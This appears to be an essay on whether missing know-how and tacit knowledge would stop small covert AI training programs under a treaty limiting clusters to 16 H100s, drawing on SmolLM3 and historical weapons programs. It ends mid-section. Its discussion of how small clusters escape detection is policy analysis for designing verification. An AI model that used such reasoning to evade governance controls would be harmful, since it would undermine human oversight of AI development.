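# Know-how and talent as limits on small secret AI programs

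## What a small secret program is, and why know-how might stop it

In AI development, know-how is everything a team must be able to do to train a good model, whether or not anyone has written it down. It includes choosing a design, preparing the data, keeping the chips busy for weeks and noticing problems early. Researchers have proposed international agreements to limit the training of the most capable models, and these proposals rely heavily on controlling computer chips. Some chips will probably escape any such controls. If a group hides enough hardware to train a capable model, will it still fail because its members lack the skill?

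A small secret program is a hidden effort to train AI models in breach of an agreement, with few people and between about a dozen and a few thousand advanced chips. The know-how argument is that such a program would fail, or at least lose years. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, comes close to this argument when he considers who might break such an agreement. He worries about secret state projects and established AI companies, but expects "rogue academics and less-resourced researchers" to make progress slowly or through some wholly new approach, "if at all". The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that has modelled hidden projects, writes in *additional research for plan a* that members of its team had "different intuitions" on the subject and remain very uncertain.

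### How developers make a language model

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. When a prediction is off, a training algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to improve it, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Training a model requires chips, data, algorithms and people who can put them together.

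The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 experts, describes how a model is developed in stages. Developers first collect text and clean it, removing duplicates and harmful material. They then pretrain the model, which means training it to predict text. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, and for leading models it takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. The resulting model has learned a great deal but is not yet very useful as an assistant. Post-training teaches it to follow instructions, reason and use tools, partly by showing it good examples and partly by rewarding good answers. This stage needs less computing than pretraining but a lot of human labour, which makes it harder for a program with few people.

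Small test runs come before the large one. A well-documented case is SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters from Hugging Face, a company that hosts and publishes open models. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) reports that the final run used 11.2 trillion tokens and took 24 days on 384 chips. Beforehand, the team trained trial versions of the same size on 50 to 100 billion tokens, under 1% of the final amount, to see which designs and data mixtures worked best.

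Reasoning alone can't always predict what will improve a model. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a long account of the same project, gives the example of scientific papers. They look like ideal training text, but adding them can make a small model worse because their narrow academic style differs so much from the general text that models learn best from. The team therefore runs tests, but these can also mislead, since some changes that help in a small run do nothing, or do harm, in a large one. A large part of the know-how is deciding which small results to trust.

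### FLOP, utilization and a sense of scale

Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers with a decimal point. For a language model a simple rule gives the total:

total FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The factor of six comes from two steps. For each parameter and token, the computer performs about two operations to make a prediction, one multiplication and one addition, and about four more to work out how to correct the parameters. GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP.

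Chips never reach their peak speed in training, because they spend time waiting for data and for one another. Utilization is the share of peak speed that a run achieves. Nvidia's H100, the usual chip for comparison, peaks at 989 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit number format. SmolLM3 ran on H100s at about 30% utilization, according to the *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025).

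Sixteen H100s could also run for a year at 40% utilization, a somewhat better figure. Sixteen chips at 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, times 0.4, times the 31.5 million seconds in a year, is about 2 × 10²³ FLOP. That is two thirds of the compute used to train GPT-3, and slightly more than the 1.9 × 10²³ that *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, estimates for SmolLM3. The table repeats this calculation for larger clusters. It also compares them with Trinity Large, a recent model with 400 billion parameters, only 13 billion of which are used for any one token, and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the state of the art in August 2025.

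| H100 chips | FLOP in one year at 40% utilization | Comparable training runs |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.0 × 10²³ | SmolLM3 (1.9 × 10²³) |
| 100 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | Trinity Large (1.3 × 10²⁴) |
| 1,000 | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | Four runs the size of DeepSeek-V3's (3 × 10²⁴ each) |

These figures overstate what the hidden group could do, because they don't include computing for tests. By the rule above, one SmolLM3-style trial on 100 billion tokens takes 1.8 × 10²¹ FLOP, or a little over three days on 16 chips. Fifty such trials would take more than five months.

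GPT-3 and SmolLM3 took similar amounts of computation to train, but SmolLM3, the later model, has about one sixtieth of the parameters and was trained on 37 times as many tokens. With its reasoning mode on, it scores 36.7% on the 2025 edition of AIME, a hard mathematics competition for American school students. Between 2020 and 2025, developers learned to get far more out of the same amount of computation. This is evidence that know-how matters, but much of that know-how is now public, because Hugging Face published the whole recipe for SmolLM3.

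### The 16-chip limit

The figure of 16 chips comes from a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a halt to frontier AI development. It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require inspectors to approve runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared, monitored facility.

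A group may therefore own exactly 16 chips, but if it keeps training on them without permission, it soon breaks the agreement. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 chips would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. They assume 50% utilization and an 8-bit number format, which doubles the chip's speed, and they call these assumptions realistic but optimistic. At 40% utilization in a 16-bit format, reaching 10²⁴ would take five years. Some of that gap depends on skill, since a team has to know how to train well at low precision and keep its chips busy.

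They chose 16 for several reasons. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so hardly any private person would exceed the limit by accident. A higher limit would make the prohibited runs easier to carry out, and a lower one would be harder to enforce. They judge that data centers with 100,000 chips are easy to find and that those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about 1,000, and think the search may become quite difficult below 100. In a later paper, Scher writes that he knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of about eight H100s in the world.

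This is why it matters whether the know-how argument holds. If inexperienced groups would waste most of their hidden computing power, negotiators could set the limit at several hundred chips, where inspectors are more likely to find violations, and could tolerate missing a few clusters. If these groups would do nearly as well as experts, the hardware limit would have to stop secret programs by itself and be set lower, where enforcement is weakest.

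The hardware limit also weakens over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a limit of 16 chips would have to drop to about five after one year and to fewer than two after two years to give the same protection. Their draft would address this by banning the relevant research. Another option is to monitor people as well as chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes checks on the "hundreds to thousands of experts" able to contribute to frontier AI or to chipmaking. Such checks are worthwhile only if a secret program needs those experts.

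### The argument in five premises

Stated in full, the know-how argument needs five things to be true:

1. A capable model requires know-how that is not in print.
2. Outsiders cannot acquire that know-how quickly.
3. More chips or more time cannot make up for the lack of it.
4. A secret program cannot recruit the people who have it.
5. AI systems cannot supply it.

Premise 1 is that something is missing from the public record. The other four rule out ways around that gap, namely learning, brute force, hiring and automation. A critic has to show only that one of these would work, so the argument is more fragile than it sounds. If each premise had an 80% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all five hold would be about one in three. They are not really independent, because evidence on one premise often bears on another. For example, know-how that is hard to write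 down would also be hard for a newcomer to learn, and perhaps for an AI system.

Published work might leave out two kinds of knowledge. The first is trade secrets, which a company could write down but deliberately withholds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the shortage of public information about how developers build their most advanced models as one of its main evidence gaps. The second is tacit knowledge, which people cannot fully put into words and learn mainly through practice or personal contact. A leak or theft can quickly expose a trade secret, but tacit knowledge is harder to steal. The stronger versions of the argument depend on tacit knowledge.

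Hugging Face's accounts support both sides on the first two premises. The playbook warns that published reports "only show what worked" and leave out the nights spent hunting for faults. It calls training a "learning-by-doing discipline", in which a team that trains a model every quarter improves much faster than one that does so every year. On the other hand, the company published its full method for SmolLM3 and remarked that matching such results would usually take "months of reverse engineering", which is a short time compared with the life of a treaty. The playbook also estimates that pretraining a model like Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024, probably now takes only "two or three people" with enough computing. This is good evidence that a program can be small, but weaker evidence about what novices can do, because the estimate comes from people who have trained many models and are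 thinking of colleagues like themselves.

Premises 2 and 3 depend a good deal on the size of the cluster. SmolLM3's final run took 384 chips for 24 days. At the same efficiency, 16 chips would need 576 days, or about 19 months, and 1,000 chips would need a little over nine days. The playbook advises a new team to build a model every two or three months. A group at the treaty's limit could not practise at that pace on models of this size. It would get one serious attempt, and a fault that nobody noticed for half a year would set it back by months. A group with 1,000 chips could fail repeatedly and learn from each failure. The know-how argument is therefore much more persuasive for small clusters than for large ones, which weakens it as a case for a looser limit.

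A group with very few chips can still do some of its research on smaller models. Scher reports that developers worked out around half of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 on less than eight H100s' worth of computing capacity. But the findings may not hold in a larger run, and the group doesn't have enough chips to check.

The remaining premises concern who or what does the work. Premise 4 would fail if even a handful of experienced engineers joined, and a secret project run by a state or an established developer might have them from the start. Premise 5 is the most likely to fail as time passes. Scher expects that by the time an agreement enters into force, AI systems will be doing a substantial share of AI research and development, "perhaps all of it".

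### Never, late or weaker

People who say that a secret program "would fail" may mean that it would never produce a capable model, that it would produce one late, or that it would finish on time with a weaker model than its hardware allowed. These claims need quite different evidence, and they would reassure an inspector to quite different degrees.

For each outcome, the fair test of the know-how argument is how the hidden group would do compared with an experienced team that had the same chips and the same amount of time. A program with 16 chips will not match a company with 100,000, whoever staffs it, but that shortfall is due to the hardware limit.

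The claim that a lack of know-how would stop a secret program permanently is the hardest of the three to support, since it requires that no amount of trial and error would be enough. A delay is easier to believe, but its value depends on what happens in the meantime. Scher and colleagues consider a halt that could last decades. Two lost years are a small part of that, but they may be decisive if inspectors use them to find the program. A weaker model is reassuring only if it falls short of the dangerous level, and Scher and colleagues concede in the same draft that nobody knows what scale of training would reach that level. The last two outcomes also overlap, because a group with a disappointing model can stop and use it or keep training and accept the delay.

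### Starting from an existing model

A group can skip most of the stages described above by starting from an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, instead of training from scratch. Someone else has already gathered the text, tested the design and completed the long training run. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and the parameters of many were public or would be. They accept that no treaty can recall parameters once they are public. Their draft sets a separate, lower cap of 10²³ FLOP on further training of older models, which 16 H100s at 40% utilization would reach in about six months.

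Further training is also cheaper than starting from scratch. Hugging Face observes that adapting a model with a trillion more tokens costs less than training a new one on ten trillion. A group can save more effort through distillation, in which one model learns from the outputs of a stronger one. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some researchers have tuned highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. But distillation needs a stronger model to copy, and cannot by itself produce a model better than the best that already exists. To go further, the group would need its own skill in post-training, which is the labour-intensive stage. The know-how argument is therefore strongest against a program that must train from scratch, and much weaker against one that can meet its goals by adapting an available model.

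## Tacit knowledge, and what secret weapons programs show about it

According to the know-how argument, a group that trains a model from scratch needs more than the many published accounts of how others have done it, because experts never write down part of what they know. Sociologists of science made this claim about laboratories long before language models existed. Scholars have since tested it on nuclear and biological weapons programs, which are the nearest precedents for a hidden AI project.

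### Knowing more than one can tell

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, introduced the idea of tacit knowledge in *Personal Knowledge* (1958). He later wrote that "we can know more than we can tell." For example, people can recognise a friend's face among thousands but can't explain how, and a cyclist can't write instructions that would let a beginner ride at the first attempt. Polanyi held that all knowledge is rooted in abilities like these.

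Harry Collins, a British sociologist, has spent much of his career studying tacit knowledge in laboratories. In his book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* he divides it into three kinds. Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could write down but haven't, sometimes because experts don't notice that others lack it. Somatic tacit knowledge is in the body, like knowing how to ride a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge, such as the unwritten rules of a language, belongs to a community, and people pick it up by living among those who use it. Collins thinks people could in principle describe the first two kinds, but he sees no way to make the third explicit.

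These three kinds of tacit knowledge would hinder a hidden team in different ways. Relational knowledge can be recovered through patient questioning or from a large store of internal documents. Somatic knowledge takes physical practice, which training a model hardly requires. Collective knowledge would be the biggest problem, because a hidden team must keep away from the community that has it.

### How seven laboratories copied a laser

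*The TEA Set* (Collins 1974) traces the spread of the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at ordinary atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory announced it in early 1970, after two years of military secrecy. The laser was not large, and the equipment cost only £500 to £2,000. Anyone who had built the simpler version could build another in a few days. In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and interviewed people at all of them. He later visited the North American laboratories where the technique had come from.

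Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried and the literature was considerable. The laboratories that succeeded had dealt directly with a group whose laser worked, through visits, telephone calls or the movement of staff. Collins counted twelve such links, four of which involved a long stay at the other laboratory. One visit was often not enough, and groups came home, failed, and went back with more questions. Collins also heard of two attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser, and both failed.

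Some of the difficulty came from secrecy between rivals. One scientist told Collins of having "always told the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". But even experts who were willing to share left things out, because they didn't know what mattered. In Physics Today's *Q&A* with him, Collins recalled a heavy capacitor that had to sit close to the top of the laser. Visitors to a working laboratory saw the metal frame that held it there. The circuit diagram was correct but didn't give the length of the wire, so someone with only the diagram would put the capacitor on the bench, and the longer wire would stop the laser from working.

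Expert advice could also make the job look harder than it was. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be very precise. A British group found such electrodes impossible to make. Another British group filed its electrodes roughly by hand, an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimates that cooperation might have saved about six months and £2,000.

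He admits that the field was new and experimental, which probably made it unusually suitable for his argument, and he accepts that a laboratory might reinvent the laser without any help. A British government laboratory and a French one came close to doing so, building the more advanced version no more than six months after the Canadians. Written accounts were also improving. By 1974 one article gave scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, though the American group that set out to follow it began by telephoning the authors.

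*Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) describes a longer delay. Russian physicists had measured the quality factor of sapphire, which describes how slowly vibrations die away in the crystal, and Western laboratories took twenty years to repeat the measurement. Collins attributes the delay partly to missing tacit knowledge and partly to mistrust, since researchers who fail to match a result may conclude that it is wrong. The laser took only months to copy, so knowing that a task depends on tacit knowledge gives little idea of how long outsiders will need to reproduce it.

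### Four kinds of know-how

When people speak of a leading AI laboratory's know-how, they usually mean a mixture of four things, only one of which is tacit knowledge.

| Kind of know-how | Example in AI | How outsiders could acquire it |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | A sense of which small test results will hold in a large training run | Practice, or long contact with someone who has it |
| Trade secret | The exact mixture of texts used for a leading model | A leak, a theft or a decision to publish |
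| Scarce but teachable skill | Dividing one training run among thousands of chips without leaving them idle | Manuals, teaching and time on a cluster |
| Routine of an organization | A rota for watching a long run, with agreed rules on who may stop it | Working together for some time |

The clearest example of tacit knowledge in AI is what researchers call taste, the ability to judge which ideas are worth trying. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote in 2016 that a PhD supervisor judges a new proposal's importance and difficulty in a split second, and that students slowly acquire the same sense. Rohin Shah, another researcher, has reported that advanced PhD students at Berkeley had much better taste than beginners, and that professors had better taste still. People therefore seem to learn taste over years of supervised research.

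The boundaries between the four also move. In 1985 Matsushita, the Japanese company now called Panasonic, was developing a bread-making machine and couldn't get the kneading right. Ikuko Tanaka, a member of the software team, became an apprentice to a hotel's head baker and noticed that he twisted the dough while stretching it. After a year of trials, the engineers had a machine that made the same movement, a skill that takes bakers years to perfect. AI developers do something similar when they turn a colleague's habits into a software library or a published guide.

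A treaty can rely on some of these barriers much more than others. A shortage of teachable skill holds back only groups that can neither hire skilled people nor wait for their own people to learn. Routines matter a great deal in an organization of a thousand people, but much less among four people in one room. How much protection would tacit knowledge give if everything else leaked?

### A stolen code base

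Suppose that a team of able programmers, none of whom has ever trained a large model, receives a leading laboratory's whole code base, manuals, logs of past experiments and internal discussions. The team would then have most of the laboratory's trade secrets. It would also gain a good part of the relational tacit knowledge, because it would learn what failed and find many things that staff mention to one another but would never think of publishing.

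The novices could not easily adapt the recipe. A leading laboratory writes its software for tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. A group with 16 chips, or with 1,000, has to shrink the design, and the code doesn't show which settings are essential and which are left over from an earlier project. The electrodes and the banister rail posed the same problem. The team can find out by experiment, but every experiment uses chips it needs for the real run.

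It would also struggle to decide what to try next. The logs record thousands of past decisions and some of the reasons for them, but it would have to make new decisions that the logs don't cover. Routines would also carry over poorly, because a manual for a rota of thirty engineers is not much use to a team of five. The training data might be missing altogether, since the code that processes text doesn't include the text itself.

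Even so, stolen software is more useful than a stolen blueprint, because someone with a blueprint still has to build the machine, and a code base is already a large part of it. The novices could run a small version on a single chip within days, change one line and watch the effect. They would probably produce a competent model by following the laboratory's recipe, but later than experts would, and they would then be slow to improve on it. This is a judgement, because the experiment is imaginary, and the nearest real cases are weapons programs that received another program's documents.

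### Nuclear programs that already had the documents

Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist, and Graham Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories for a 1995 study of weapons design, reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996). Designers told them that a newcomer with a suitable background in physics needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully competent. The United States had only about fifty good designers in the late 1980s by one estimate, and about seventy by another. One designer tried to put everything into a classified textbook but gave up because the subject was "too dynamic".

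These designers worked mainly with computer simulations, which they did not entirely trust. Every simulation leaves out some of the physics, and the designer has to judge which approximations are safe. Full tests were few and expensive, and a test gave an overall result that several theories might explain. An AI developer faces much the same problem when deciding whether a finding from a small run will hold in a large one. MacKenzie and Spinardi caution that many weapons designers opposed a test ban and had a reason to stress how much their craft depended on testing, which weakens this evidence. The few who supported a ban also agreed that tacit knowledge mattered.

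History partly supports the designers. In 1942 J. Robert Oppenheimer, who was about to lead the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, thought that three experienced physicists and about as many younger ones could probably solve the theoretical problems of the bomb. Within three years of opening, the laboratory had a technical staff of around 3,000. The physics was reasonably well understood from the start, and much of the effort went into practical engineering.

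Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, is the case most like the stolen code base. It opened in September 1952, and staff with the right clearance could read what Los Alamos had written, but few of them had designed a weapon. Their first two tests, in 1953, failed, a third in 1954 gave less than a tenth of the expected yield, and the first success came in March 1955. The failures were partly due to Livermore's choice to try new designs when it could have copied proven ones. This fits the thought experiment, in which documents help a team much more to repeat a result than to go beyond it.

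Livermore's record is also valuable because the lab could draw on the existing American stock of nuclear material, as a hidden AI program would draw on chips it already had. Every other weapons program had to produce its own material while it worked on a design, and usually spent far more on the material than on the design. The dates of the foreign programs, which MacKenzie and Spinardi collected, therefore show only roughly how much know-how mattered.

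| Program | Start | First test | Help with the design from an earlier program |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | None |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | Detailed documents from spies |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | Scientists who had worked at Los Alamos |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | None known |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | Very little |

Copying was surprisingly hard even for the programs that had help. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, asked for 70 people but needed many times that number. He later said that the documents from the spy Klaus Fuchs had not substantially reduced the amount of experimental work. The British, who had more than twenty scientists who had been at Los Alamos, hoped to avoid repeating the original work. They planned an atomic research establishment of fewer than 400 people, but by early 1952 the program employed more than 5,000, not counting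 industrial workers. American officials have said that China gave Pakistan a proven design, and Pakistan still took several years to master it.

The same dates count against the view that personal contact is decisive. Britain had the veterans and took five years. The Soviet Union had only documents and took four, and France had neither and took five. Money and political priority probably explain more of the differences than contact does. The first nuclear tests of all these foreign programs also seem to have succeeded, which counts against the know-how argument. Their teams had relearned what they lacked before they tried a full explosion.

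Iraq's nuclear weapons program is the best example of one that obtained nearly everything except experience. It began in the mid-1970s, searched the open literature thoroughly, acquired relevant software and bought specialised equipment from Western companies, but it still had no bomb by 1991. MacKenzie and Spinardi report the view that its main weakness was a shortage of skilled people, although an Israeli air raid in 1981 had also destroyed the reactor it may have been relying on.

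### Biological weapons and the cost of hiding

Living organisms are harder to standardise than machine parts, so tacit knowledge should matter most in biology. In *Barriers to bioweapons*, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) argues that intangible factors, such as how scientists work together and pass on their skills, have limited biological weapons programs of every size. She finds the same effects in the small programs of South Africa and the Japanese religious cult Aum Shinrikyo as in much larger ones. In her later book of the same title, she argues that secrecy adds to the difficulty, because the precautions a covert program takes against discovery conflict with what scientists need to produce knowledge. Her evidence includes interviews with participants in the Russian and American programs, which reviewers in ISSF's *Roundtable 9 3* singled out for praise.

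Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, is the usual example of a small group whose biological weapons program failed. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, led a project of several years on the cult, and Danzig, Sageman, Leighton and colleagues reported the results in *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011). When he presented the work, Danzig attributed the difference between the cult's chemical and biological efforts to skill. According to Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), he said that biology requires "a hands-on feel for growing bacteria", whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe. Philipp Bleek, in *Aum Shinrikyo’s biological weapons efforts*, calls this biological program the most extensive non-state one yet discovered, and adds that repeated failure did not dissuade the cult.

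This is good evidence that money and determination don't guarantee success. It is weaker evidence about tacit knowledge, because one group succeeded in one field and failed in the other, and the fields differ in many ways. Researchers can also study only the programs that have been, in Bleek's words, "unearthed to date", and a competent group might never have been discovered. This is less of a problem for nuclear programs, since a test usually reveals them, but a secret AI program could succeed and stay hidden.

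Ben Ouagrham-Gormley has also applied her conclusion to AI. According to a George Mason University summary of her views (2024), AI and other new technologies do not remove the barrier, because new tools create problems that people need new expertise to deal with. She said this in January 2024, when AI systems could do far less technical work on their own than they can now.

### Bad management as the cause

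Jacques Hymans (2012), in *Achieving nuclear ambitions*, offers another explanation for the failures. He finds that at least half of the nuclear weapons projects that states have launched since 1970 failed outright, and most of the others took far longer than their leaders expected, even though hardware and knowledge had spread around the world. He blames the way governments treated their scientists. States that run on rules and professional standards tend to let experts get on with the work, while rulers who treat public offices as personal favours tend to interfere, which harms the project.

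The Carnegie Endowment's 2013 review of Hymans's book describes two of his cases. Yugoslavia had a nuclear program from the 1940s, but it was poorly organized and lost scientists to the West. After India's test in 1974, Tito ordered his generals to build a bomb, but they did not build one. In China, by contrast, Nie Rongzhen, a gifted organizer, had the freedom to manage the scientists well. In the University of Louisville's *Grawemeyer winner says scientists hold key to nuclear weapons success*, Hymans later said that the key to motivation was "to respect the scientists, to respect science".

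If Hymans is right, some of the failures that others attribute to missing know-how had a different cause. Iraq is among his cases. ISSF's *Roundtable 6 3*, a discussion by security scholars, praises the book and summarises its main finding: success or failure depends more on internal conditions than external ones. A dictator's small secret AI program might therefore ruin itself through fear and interference, but a handful of colleagues who chose to work together would have few managers to interfere with them.

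### Newcomers who managed

In 1964 Livermore began the Nth Country Experiment to learn how much protection secrecy gave. The name reflected the fact that nobody knew which country would be next to get the bomb. The laboratory hired new physics PhDs and asked them to design a nuclear weapon from unclassified sources alone. It chose them for their ignorance of the subject, according to Nautilus' *How three students designed an atomic bomb*. Three people took part, one replacing another who left. One participant described the work as "truly a do-it-yourself project" in records published by the National Security Archive (2025). After three person-years of work over about two and a half years, they had a design that the laboratory's own experts judged credible.

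Nobody built the weapon, and the history of Los Alamos suggests that building is most of the difficulty. The verdict on the design also came from experts, not a test. But the experiment does undermine the claim that outsiders need five or ten years of working with an experienced designer before they can design any weapon at all. The designers MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed were refining very sophisticated weapons, and a simple first design leaves more room for error. The experiment may even be more relevant to AI than to bombs, because in AI the finished design is a program that a team with chips can run at once.

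R. Scott Kemp (2014) poses a stronger challenge in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*. He studied the history of gas centrifuges, which many states have used to enrich uranium, and concluded that nearly all states could build the basic 1960s type without foreign help. He told MIT News that his team went through the records of 21 centrifuge programs and interviewed their technical directors. Previously secret American and British government studies support his conclusion. Kemp adds that such programs are extremely hard to detect.

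The number of people required had also fallen sharply. The American enrichment plant of the Second World War employed about 12,000 people at its peak. Kemp writes, in a passage quoted in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025), that by the 1960s "a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians" could build a centrifuge plant able to supply one bomb a year. Most of the know-how behind the first plant had become unnecessary because engineers had found a better method. Hugging Face's estimate of two or three people suggests that language models have changed in a similar way since GPT-3.

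Kemp and Hymans seem to disagree because they are answering different questions. Kemp asks what a competent team could do and finds the technology within nearly everyone's reach, while Hymans asks how often governments allow a team to be competent and finds that most attempts failed or dragged on. Neither thinks that withholding technology explains much of how these programs turned out. For a treaty, Kemp's question is safer to plan around, because inspectors can't count on a secret program being badly run.

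The Soviet case also supports this side of the argument. Spies delivered about 10,000 pages of technical material from the American project, which probably brought the first Soviet bomb forward, but the Soviet Union could have developed one within a few years without any spying. Khariton's remark that the documents saved little experimental work implies that documents alone transferred less than one might expect, and that a capable team could produce most of what was missing itself. Overall, the nuclear record is much better evidence that a lack of tacit knowledge delays a program by a few years than that it stops one permanently.

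MacKenzie and Spinardi give three reasons not to exaggerate their findings. Once one group has succeeded, others know the task is possible and can concentrate on the methods that worked. Relevant skills also exist outside weapons programs, above all in civilian nuclear power. Finally, past programs may have been more ambitious than necessary, so a group that wanted only a crude weapon might need less skill. Experts dispute this last point. Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, argued in the 1970s that a very small group could build a crude bomb if it had the material, but he later put his name to an assessment that placed more emphasis on the need for experienced people.

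### What carries over to AI

All three reasons apply more strongly to AI. It is widely known that capable language models are possible and roughly how developers make them. Ordinary companies and universities teach most of the relevant skills. A model well below the frontier may also be good enough for a hidden group's purpose.

Building a bomb also takes many kinds of expertise that a training run does not. *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article by Michael Aaron Dennis in the CIA's journal, starts with a list of what a state would need: enriched uranium or plutonium, chemists, processing plants, specialists in materials and electronics, an institution able to manage large construction projects, and a test site. A group that already has chips, and the power and cooling to run them, has most of the physical resources it needs for a training run.

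Software also removes a difficulty found throughout the history of lasers and bombs, where two devices built to the same design may not behave alike. Collins heard of a British group that made what it believed was an exact copy of a working laser, but the copy didn't work and the group gave up. Weapons designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi that materials vary from batch to batch and that no specification is complete. Copies of a program are identical. They can still behave differently on different chips, but engineers have far fewer hidden variables to look for, and nobody needs manual skill.

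Testing is also easier in AI. A nuclear test destroyed the device and the instruments nearest to it, whereas engineers can measure almost anything they choose during a training run, and can stop and restart it. Even 16 H100s can finish a SmolLM3-style trial in days. A team can therefore make and correct far more mistakes in a year than a weapons designer could in a career, which is a good reason to doubt that engineers need five or ten years to acquire good judgement about AI. Hardly anyone has had that long anyway, since GPT-3 dates from 2020 and even the most experienced engineers have had only a little over six years with models of that size.

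Only judgement about experiments still looks like laboratory craft. A group at the 16-chip limit can run plenty of small trials but perhaps only one large one. This puts it, unlike a group with 1,000 chips, in a similar position to the weapons designers, who could run simulations easily but had very few real tests.

Secrecy could also hamper a secret AI program, depending on how the program is organised. In the covert weapons programs that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley studied, secrecy kept scientists from learning from one another. A state that scattered its AI project over several closed sites would risk the same problem. A team of five in one place would not, but it would lose the visits and telephone calls that the laser builders relied on. At present, the team could make up for much of this loss by reading what others publish. A treaty that also restricted research, as the draft by Scher and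 colleagues would, might leave it with less and less new work to read.

Skills may also fade over a long treaty. MacKenzie and Spinardi suggest that if states stopped designing and producing nuclear weapons for about two generations, the tacit knowledge might die out and later builders would have to reinvent much of the work. Experience with the very largest training runs could die out in the same way after a halt of several decades. The experience that a small program needs would fade much less, because the draft treaty still allows approved runs that would keep 16 chips busy for years. That lawful work would maintain the skills for training at the scale a hidden cluster could reach.

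## Finding and fixing faults in a training run

Long training runs rarely go to plan, and engineers spend much of their time working out why a run is slow, unstable or learning badly. This makes fault-finding a good test of premise 1, the claim that building a capable model requires unpublished know-how. A newcomer with chips and manuals will waste months if only people with years of practice can find these faults, but the premise is much weaker if patiently ruling out causes is enough.

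During training, a program called a data loader feeds text to the chips in batches, and after each batch, or step, the chips adjust the model's parameters. Engineers watch throughput, which is the number of tokens processed per second, and loss, which measures how far off the model's predictions are and should fall over time. At intervals they save a checkpoint, a full copy of the model to go back to if something breaks.

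### Four faults in the SmolLM3 run

Hugging Face had trained several models before SmolLM3, and its team worked through a checklist before starting the run on 384 H100s. Throughput still collapsed within hours. This had not happened in any test run, so the engineers listed what had changed. The full dataset of about 24 terabytes had replaced smaller samples, the planned number of steps was much larger, and some hardware might have begun to fail under sustained load. They suspected the hardware first, but their monitoring then showed that the big drop in speed coincided with slow disk reads. The data sat on a shared network system that moves less-used files to slower remote storage when it fills up. Other teams' files had nearly filled it, and it began moving out training data during the run. The engineers copied the dataset onto drives inside every server and kept a spare server loaded with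 the same data.

Sharp, brief drops in throughput continued, although the hardware monitors showed nothing wrong. The team ran the same job on a single server and saw the same drops whichever server it used, which ruled out a broken part. The team had also ruled out storage, so the only remaining possibility was the planned number of steps. When the engineers cut it from about 3 million to 32,000, the drops shrank. The cause was the data loader, which built a very large index that took up more memory the longer the planned run. The team then realised that it had never used this loader for a large run, because its previous model, SmolLM2, had used a different one. It copied the old loader into the new software and throughput recovered.

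With the old loader, the loss curve became noisier. This time the engineers had to rule out hardly any possible causes, because they remembered a similar bug from a few years earlier that shuffled documents but left the sequences inside each batch in order. They checked the loader and found that it read each document straight through, so one long, low-quality file of computer code could fill a whole batch and make the loss jump. Reshuffling the data took about an hour.

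The team started the run again, and for two days it looked fine, with steady throughput and a smooth loss curve. At around 1 trillion tokens, the engineers compared SmolLM3's test scores with those of SmolLM2 checkpoints from the same stage of training. SmolLM3 had 3 billion parameters and better data, but it scored worse than SmolLM2, which had 1.7 billion. SmolLM3's loss was still falling and its scores were still rising, but more slowly than they should have.

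The engineers had already tested every change in design and data since SmolLM2, so they turned to the training software. The most obvious untested difference was tensor parallelism, a method of splitting each layer of a model between chips. SmolLM3 needed two chips, while SmolLM2 had fitted on one. The team trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with SmolLM3's design both with and without the split, and the split version was consistently worse. Both chips were using the same random seed, the number that fixes a series of random draws, to set their starting parameters. As a result, the two parts of each layer began with related values when they should have been independent. The team found the error within a day of noticing the gap, corrected it with a few lines of code, and restarted training from the beginning, discarding the trillion tokens of training already done.

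### Why the loss curve looked normal

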